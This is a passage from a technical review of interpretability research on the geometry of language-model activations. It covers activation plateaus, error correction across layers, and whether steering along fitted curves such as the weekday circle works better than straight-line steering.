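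The steady curves are weak evidence for this conclusion. Each curve shows movement as a share of the total distance between the two endpoints, so it doesn't show whether that distance was small. Untrained models also give nearly straight curves. In larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

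There is better evidence that stable regions grow with training and model size. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the curves were almost straight in untrained OLMo models and became more step-like as training went on. They were also sharper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Maps of planes through three activations showed a smooth gradient turning into separate blocks with narrow borders. A path between two prompts typically crossed one such border, while hundreds or thousands of units in the network changed sign.

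These borders may separate different words as much as different meanings, because the prompts in the examples differ only in their last word, and the last token's activation still depends heavily on that word after one layer. Osman and colleagues found that activations of the same noun form a cloud in early layers.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward steps. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feedforward outputs fixed along the path between two activations, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. The Jacobians of the feedforward steps were largest at the boundary, so a Jacobian computed at the original activation can badly underestimate the effect of a larger perturbation.

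### Rotating an activation or changing its length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared rotations with changes of length that moved the activation equally far. In Pythia-410M, activations in the middle layers have a length of about 15 to 25. A rotation that moved an activation by 1 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368, while a change of length by 1 raised it by 0.009. Rotation raised the loss about 43 times as much as a change of length at this distance, but only 5.4 times as much at a distance of 5.

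A test of subject–verb agreement gave the opposite result. At a distance of 5, changing the activations' length lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotating them lowered it only to 87.9%.

Vardhan and Teja's rotations damaged the loss, even though a distance of 1 is a rotation of only 2 to 4 degrees. This seems to contradict the plateaus, but Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token at eight successive layers, while the plateau experiments change one token at one layer. Many small errors may add up to more than the later layers can absorb.

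Direction doesn't matter more than length in every model. In TinyLlama, changing an activation's length raised the loss about five times as much as rotating it slightly. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the difference comes from the type of normalisation, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and Pythia uses LayerNorm. But both types remove most of the effect of an activation's overall length before the next step uses it, so this explanation is incomplete.

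Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, similarly found that changing an activation's direction had more effect than changing its length, in ten models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda changed the large part of the activation that lies outside the directions closest to the next-token prediction. Scrambling this part's coordinates without changing its length gave a KL divergence of 2.846, while halving its length gave 0.047, a ratio of 60. But scrambling also moves the vector farther. It leaves the vector almost at right angles to the original, a distance of about 1.41 times the original length, while halving moves it by only 0.5 times that length. If the response grew with the square of the distance, this difference alone would give a ratio of 8.

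### Real and synthetic activations

Activations can have a low estimated intrinsic dimension and still form a flat, uneven cloud. One test is whether the model responds differently to real activations than to random points from a cloud with the same mean and covariance.

Giglemiani and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2 Small. They moved real and synthetic activations towards random points and recorded the step at which the late activation had moved by 20. Real activations needed larger steps to reach this threshold than random points from the matched cloud did. They also needed larger steps than activations built from a sparse autoencoder's learned directions, even when the researchers matched how often those directions occur and the angles between them.

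Steps from a real activation had more effect when they led towards another real activation than towards a random point. On average, the effect rose most steeply 52% of the way to a real activation, compared with 65% of the way to a random point.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference in larger Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but synthetic activations from the matched cloud became shorter at many layers. At the best layer for each model, this change in length separated real from synthetic activations with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. To shorten an activation, a layer must add a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. Over the following layers, the synthetic activations gradually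 began to grow at the normal rate.

A path between two real activations usually crossed a barrier, a stretch where the layers pushed nearby points apart, while a path between two synthetic activations generally did not. Barrier height distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996.

These results show that real activations have structure beyond their mean and covariance, and that the models' computations depend on it. This favours some form of the surface claim over a flat cloud. But a collection of separate pieces would explain the barriers at least as well as Mabrok's single connected manifold, and tight clusters would also produce them.

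### Are some directions special?

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether plateaus end sooner along directions that represent a feature, such as gender, than along mixtures of such directions. They found plateaus in their main model, Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had listed Gemma as an exception.

They rotated activations at layer 2 without changing their length and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that both directions could reach.

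They built 33 contrastive directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then took 318 pairs of nearly perpendicular directions and rotated activations towards many mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of a step along the two directions, scaled so that each direction alone breaks the plateau at 1. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

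x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1

At p = 2 the curve is a circle, so a mixture leaves the plateau at the same scaled distance as either direction alone. As p increases, the curve bulges towards a square, and mixtures have to go further to leave the plateau. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a step along one of them. This factor is 1.05 at p = 2.3 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

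| Directions | Mean p | Median p | Extra length for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. The mean for contrastive directions was between 2.24 and 2.63 in all six models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It stayed in that range when the researchers changed the layer, threshold or measure. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

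### What p = 2 and p above 2 imply

If a small step δ moves the late activation by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the squared distance is δᵀJᵀJδ, a quadratic form whose contours are ellipses. A smooth model therefore gives p = 2 for small enough steps, provided the two directions have independent effects. An exponent above 2 describes steps large enough to leave the plateau, where the quadratic approximation need not hold, so it doesn't imply that the model isn't smooth.

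A quadratic form in a space of 4,096 coordinates has at most 4,096 independent directions of sensitivity. Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have coordinates (superposition). These features can't all be at right angles, so each one has a small component along others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these small components while still responding to the features that are present.

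When the exponent p is above 2, a step spread over several perpendicular features gives a smaller sum of pth powers than a step of the same length along a single feature. For example, a step of length 1 spread evenly over 100 such features moves 0.1 along each. The sum is 1 at p = 2, the same as for a step along a single feature, but falls to about 0.5 at p = 2.3 and 0.1 at p = 3.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a small artificial network with known features, which gave p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave values of 2.3 to 2.6. The values in language models might therefore be low because contrastive directions match the true features imperfectly. But in preliminary work, directions chosen to maximise p did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

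A quadratic response can also give a fitted p above 2 if the two directions partly cancel. Suppose they move the late activation equally far, and the two movements have a cosine similarity of −0.09. An even mixture then has to be about 5% longer to break the plateau. The resulting tilted ellipse differs from the curve for p = 2.3 by less than 1%, and typical fitting errors were up to 2%. However, the cancellation would have to occur in most contrastive pairs but not in the controls, which seems unlikely. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this explanation. If it is right, the two movements would then reinforce each other and p would fall below 2.

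### How this compares with the manifold picture

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might be unrelated to individual features. Real activations might lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and later layers might move activations back to it after a small step off it.

This could explain the plateaus, but it doesn't easily explain why p is above 2. A tangent space contains every mixture of its directions. If gender and wealth are both tangent directions, so is an even mixture of them, and we wouldn't expect a model that only removed the off-manifold part of a step to respond differently to the mixture. Where two pieces of a stratified space cross, however, a step along either piece stays in the space, but a mixture of the two leaves it. Yet the mixture of gender and wealth seems meaningful, since Gemma wrote about a homeless woman when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim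 steered it in that direction.

### Nuisance direction or corrected error?

If a step along some direction barely changes the output, the direction may be a nuisance direction, meaning one along which rewording a text moves its activation. Or the step may have left the manifold, and later layers may have removed the error. A text could produce the new activation in the first case but not in the second, even though the output looks the same in both.

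A step may also have no effect because later layers don't read its direction, even though the step persists, or because they recompute the information from other tokens. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replacing the final token's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt that had a different answer had almost no effect. Making the replacement after every remaining layer led the model to choose the new answer on all 64 test prompts. The new activation came from a real text and carried a different meaning, so neither a nuisance direction nor an off-manifold error explains the weak response to the single replacement.

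Several experiments suggest that later layers remove some errors. Finlayson and colleagues' synthetic activations became more like real ones as they passed through the network. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations along their main directions of variation and found that they tended to drift back towards the average path, especially from the middle layers.

Guda rotated a small, highly variable part of the activation by about 100 degrees. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, this part was within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. The models may not have actively corrected the rotation. If later layers add the same vector to both the original and the rotated part, and that vector is 50 times as long as either part, the angle between them falls below 2 degrees even though the difference between them is unchanged.

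Opposition between layers doesn't prove error correction either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other on ordinary text in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2. GPT-2 has plateaus without this cancellation, so plateaus don't depend on it.

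An experimenter could distinguish nuisance directions from corrected errors by taking two steps of equal length from the same anchor, one towards a paraphrase's activation and one off the manifold. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) already takes the first kind of step by replacing a prompt's activation with that of a meaning-preserving variant. For the second kind, *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) scores how far an activation is from the manifold by its average distance to the nearest activations in a stored collection.

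The experimenter would then follow both steps through the later layers. If the model corrects only off-manifold errors, the off-manifold step should shrink and its score should return to normal, while the paraphrase step should persist longer. If the two steps shrink equally, the model is reducing all small differences. If neither shrinks and the output stays the same, later layers don't use either one. Both steps should keep the same final token, and the experimenter should also run the test with the other tokens removed, so that the model can't recompute the original activation from them.

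None of these studies makes this comparison. Dasgupta and colleagues use exchanges to compare paraphrases with changes of meaning, but they have no off-manifold control and measure only the output. The score is too coarse for small steps, because even the nearest of thousands of stored activations is usually far away. A collection of many paraphrases of the same anchor would help. Finlayson and colleagues compared activations from random documents and expect the geometry to be more complex for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts.

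## Steering along fitted curves and along straight lines

Steering usually means adding a vector to an activation, which moves it in a straight line. If activations lie on a curved manifold, a long straight move should leave the manifold and produce odd outputs, while a move along it should produce outputs like those the model gives for ordinary text. Researchers have tested this by fitting curves to the activations for single concepts, such as the days of the week. Between the endpoints, following these curves often gives more natural outputs than following a straight line. But the curved paths use more information than the straight ones, and a straight move can work as well when it is short or when only its endpoint matters.

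### What the circle predicts

Suppose the average activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.78 from the circle, 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the furthest, Saturday. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. The straight path therefore passes through activations that don't clearly indicate any day.

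Both paths start at Monday and end at Thursday, so any difference between them has to appear on the way.

### Curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. For each task, they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged them across prompts with the same correct answer. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

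They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probability the model gave each possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. They took the square roots of these averages before fitting the curve, because the straight-line distance between the square roots of two distributions is proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart the distributions are.

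| Task | Answers | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | In a straight line | Unnaturalness of steering: along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations compare distances between activations with distances between outputs. In both columns, the output distances are measured along the output curve, which favours the activation curve.

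The very high correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence of geometric order than they look. If the average activations for the 91 ages were all equally far apart, a curve that visited them in numerical order would still have a length roughly proportional to the number of years it covered, and so would the output curve if the model answered confidently. The correlation along the curves would then be close to 1, even though the activations contained no information about which ages are similar. For weekdays and months, the researchers took the order from the positions of the averages in the first two principal components, so the loop there reflects the geometry of the activations.

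### One path, from Monday to Thursday

Each weekday is the correct answer to seven of the 49 weekday prompts. A path from Monday to Thursday starts at the average activation for the seven prompts whose answer is Monday and ends at the average for the seven whose answer is Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along it. They replaced a prompt's last-token activation with each point in turn, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

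Steering along the curve moves most of the probability from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along straight lines makes it jump between answers that are not neighbours, an effect called "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together have a higher probability than any single answer.

If the averages lay on a flat circle and each day's score were a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates, Tuesday and Wednesday would still score highest near the middle of the line, though only by a small margin. The jump therefore suggests that the averages extend into more dimensions, as they would on a curve that bends in many directions. But seven equidistant clusters would produce the same jump, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be closer to those two than to any other day.

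To measure how natural an output distribution p is, Wurgaft and colleagues found the nearest distribution q on the output curve and computed the Bhattacharyya distance

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when p and q are identical. It is 0.35 when p is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and q gives Monday all the probability. The table shows the sum over the 50 points of a path, averaged over many paths. Straight paths scored 2.6 to 3.0 times as high as curved ones.

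The straight weekday paths averaged a total of 0.93, equivalent to fewer than three such evenly split outputs among the 50. Most of their outputs must therefore be close to natural ones, with the unnatural ones confined to a short stretch. This fits the plateaus around single activations. On the straight age paths, the average output was 0.27 from the curve, so unnatural outputs were much more common.

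### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and didn't use the activation curve. They then used R² to measure how closely the resulting path followed that curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
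|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the correlations, because the search could have found a different route to the same outputs. However, it could change only the first 32 principal components, which limited the routes it could find. A path whose outputs have to pass through "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" is also likely to pass near the average activations for those answers, whatever shape it takes between them.

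### Is curvature the reason?

A straight path from age 20 to age 80 uses only the average activations for those two ages. The curve between them also uses the 59 averages in between and their order. Its outputs may be orderly simply because it passes through each age in turn. It would be fairer to compare the curve with a path that joins the same averages by short straight segments. If that path worked as well as the smooth curve, the benefit would come from using the intermediate averages. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report this comparison.

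They also don't report fitting a curve with one answer left out. If they fitted the weekday curve without any Wednesday prompts and the path still produced "Wednesday" between Tuesday and Thursday, that would be good evidence for a continuous curve. Their spline passes exactly through every average, but a smooth curve can do this for any set of points.

The researchers also replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation on straight paths, but only the 64-dimensional part on curved ones, keeping the rest of each prompt's activation. This probably makes no difference for weekdays and letters. Those tasks have 49 and 48 prompts, so their activations vary in at most 48 and 47 directions, and the 64 dimensions should include all of them. It could matter for months and ages, which have 84 and 909 prompts, but the curve's advantage was about the same size there.

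A two-dimensional version of the experiment makes it less likely that memorised order alone explains the results. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words generated by a random walk between neighbouring squares. They then fitted a curved sheet to the average activations for the squares. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and steering along the other did the reverse. The model must have learned this arrangement from the prompt, because the grid wasn't in its training data.

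### Learning a path without labels

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model, with many wordings of each question. They claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation can be learned, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

Their method doesn't require the correct answer to any prompt or the order of the answers. They train a small network, the encoder, to map activations to points whose distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then use the encoder's Jacobian to assign a length to every small step in activation space, and search for the shortest path between two activations. The table shows their average unnaturalness scores, which are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

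| Path | Part replaced | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline | 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned | All 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

When both paths stayed within the 64 dimensions, the straight line was about as natural as the spline. For weekdays this means little, because neither path steered the model well. A weekday was the most likely next token at only 4% to 5% of the points, and the target day was the top answer at the end of only 29% of the paths. For months and ages, both kinds of path always ended with the target as the top answer, and the straight path was slightly more natural.

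It is unclear why the spline did so much better in the original study. One possible reason is the range of wordings. With 21 versions of each weekday question, the part of the activation outside the 64 dimensions, which both paths leave unchanged, varies with the wording and may affect whether the model starts its reply with a day or some other word.

The learned path was 12 times as natural as the better alternative on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, since only the learned path replaces the whole activation. They leave a straight path with full replacement to future work, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the path's shape.

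For weekdays, they checked the encoder by computing step lengths directly from the Jacobian of the model's remaining layers. The two methods gave paths that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. But both searches started from the same straight line, so they would also agree if neither moved far from it. In that case, a straight path with full replacement would do about as well as the learned one.

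A path can also score well on naturalness without passing through the intermediate values in order. The score measures the distance to the nearest point anywhere on the output curve, so it doesn't penalise skipping. In the experiment on ages, the spline passed through 95% of the ages between its endpoints, while the learned path passed through only 14%.

### Steering the mean of a distribution

Unlike the day of the week, the mean of a set of numbers can vary continuously. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean ranged from 300 to 700, the average activation for each mean lay on a smooth curve.

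They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Along the straight path, outputs with a mean of 500 were much too spread out. Along a spline through the averages, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

Steering along a straight line could work in principle. The logarithm of a normal density is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. For a fixed σ, the only part that depends on both x and μ is μx/σ², which is linear in μ. If the model's logits followed this formula exactly and were linear in the activation, activations for different means could lie on a straight line, and the midpoint between the activations for 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The failure of straight steering must come from departures from these conditions, such as inaccurate probabilities far from the mean or the normalisation step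 before the logits.

Leaving this curve also doesn't necessarily mean leaving the manifold of all text. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the predictions were too spread out for about 300 tokens. Ordinary inputs can therefore produce broad predictions too. The straight path leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it might stay close to a larger surface on which the standard deviation also varies.

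The study also shows that a direction can be accurate only locally. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 again made the outputs more spread out. Steering along a path that changed direction gradually, using probes for all the means, kept the spread about right, but only between 300 and 500. The experiments cover only numerical prompts, and continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language, according to the paper.

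### A model of how steering damages the output

Strong steering often makes text incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by assuming that activations lie near a manifold and that the remaining layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold.

They use pairs of completions, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

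preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which of the two the model favours, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still do the task. For a steering vector multiplied by m, they model reliability as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

where m₀ is a point at which the straight path meets the manifold, and L and p control how fast reliability falls. They fit separate values of all three for positive and negative m. Preference is then (αm + β)D(m) + b, where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. Utility is a constant times D(m), plus another constant.

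As an example, take m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, with α = 1 and β = b = 0.

| Strength m | Reliability D | Preference mD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

For small m, reliability hardly changes and preference grows almost linearly. Beyond m = 2, stronger steering has less effect because the loss of reliability outweighs the extra push.

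Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. The formulas describe the curves well, but the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. They never measured how far an activation is from the manifold. With separate settings for positive and negative steering, a preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves that rise, bend and level off.

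Other mechanisms could produce similar curves. When m is very large, the steering vector makes up nearly all of the activation, and normalisation removes most of the effect of lengthening the vector further. This would explain why the curves level off even if there were no manifold.

The utility score is also flawed because it counts only the probabilities of two particular completions. It falls when the model gives more probability to any other text, including a good review in different words. A more direct test would measure the distance from steered activations to those of ordinary text and check whether that distance predicts incoherent output better than step size does.

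### When a straight step is enough

One way to check whether a straight step is short enough is to divide the distance along the curve by the straight-line distance. The figures below are for evenly spaced points on a unit circle.

| Move | Angle | Distance along the curve ÷ straight distance | Greatest distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30° | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| One weekday | 51° | 1.03 | 0.10 |
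| Two weekdays | 103° | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Three weekdays | 154° | 1.38 | 0.78 |

On such a circle, a straight line stays close to the curve from Monday to Tuesday but not from Monday to Thursday. Real curves bend through more dimensions, so a straight step may stray from them sooner.

Two studies suggest that this ratio affects how much nonlinear steering helps. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio varies from concept to concept, and that their nonlinear method had the largest advantage over straight steering where the ratio was high. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) steered between personas, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They followed chains of neighbouring personas in a set of about 2,000, so they didn't need to know the personas' order in advance. Their method also had most of its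 advantage over straight steering where the ratio was high, and it reduces to straight steering where the ratio is close to 1.

*PersonaManifold* also shows that straight lines account for neither curvature nor the uneven spread of activations over directions. In Llama, straight-line distance correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third in 62.1% of cases. Adjusting for the uneven spread raised this to 64.3%, measuring distance along chains of neighbours raised it to 65.8%, and doing both raised it to 68.2%.

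Steering along a straight line also depends on the model responding predictably to the step. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests this with 14 directions, comparing each with the difference Δμ between two average activations. Its linear rule assumes that only the part of a step along Δμ affects the behaviour. For example, if a direction has a cosine of 0.46 with Δμ and side effects allow a push 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, the predicted effect is 1.5 × 0.46, or 69% of that of Δμ. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six cases, although the rule underestimated the effect in two places. A linear approximation can therefore be good enough for choosing a direction, at least for steps with limited side effects. This doesn't show that the steps stay on a manifold, because the model may also respond linearly to steps that leave it.

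For some purposes, the path doesn't matter. Someone who wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday can insert the Thursday activation directly. In Oozeer and colleagues' experiments, the straight path and the spline gave the target exactly the same probability at the end because they ended at the same point. Curves are useful mainly for intermediate values, such as a mean of 500 or a mild version of a trait. A feature that is either present or absent may have no meaningful intermediate values.

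Curved methods have also not eliminated the side effects of steering in general use. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts. One of them rotates activations towards a target direction without changing their length, so the activations move along a sphere. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects, and side effects generally grew with steering strength. A sphere isn't a curve fitted to a particular concept, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from better geometry.

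### Many curves, or one manifold?

Each fitted curve describes one concept in one kind of prompt, and the best-fitting shape can change with the question. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about people and dates. A circle fitted the activations best when the question was who did something first, while separate clusters fitted best when it was about seasons. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, so a good fit to a circle doesn't rule out the others.

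Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise to the fitted dimensions made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random dimensions had almost no effect. This shows that the models use information in those fitted dimensions, but not that they use the shape, since most random directions have little effect on the output anyway.

The weekday circle is part of a larger shape. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for days up to 20 days after a starting day, and the model was less certain about days further ahead. When they grouped the prompts by the number of days added, each group formed a circle, and the circles together resembled a curved cylinder. Steering around one circle changed the day in order and kept the model's uncertainty roughly the same. A single loop through averages over all the prompts leaves out the second direction, along the cylinder, in which uncertainty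 changes.

Averaging also removes most of the variation that the paraphrase claims are about. The original weekday experiment uses one template, and the later one pools 21 wordings of each question. Neither shows whether a reworded question moves the activation along the curve, to a parallel curve or somewhere else. One could fit a weekday curve to prompts with one wording and use it to steer prompts with another. If the answers still changed in order, the direction for the day would be at least partly independent of the wording, which the proposed split between semantic and nuisance directions requires.
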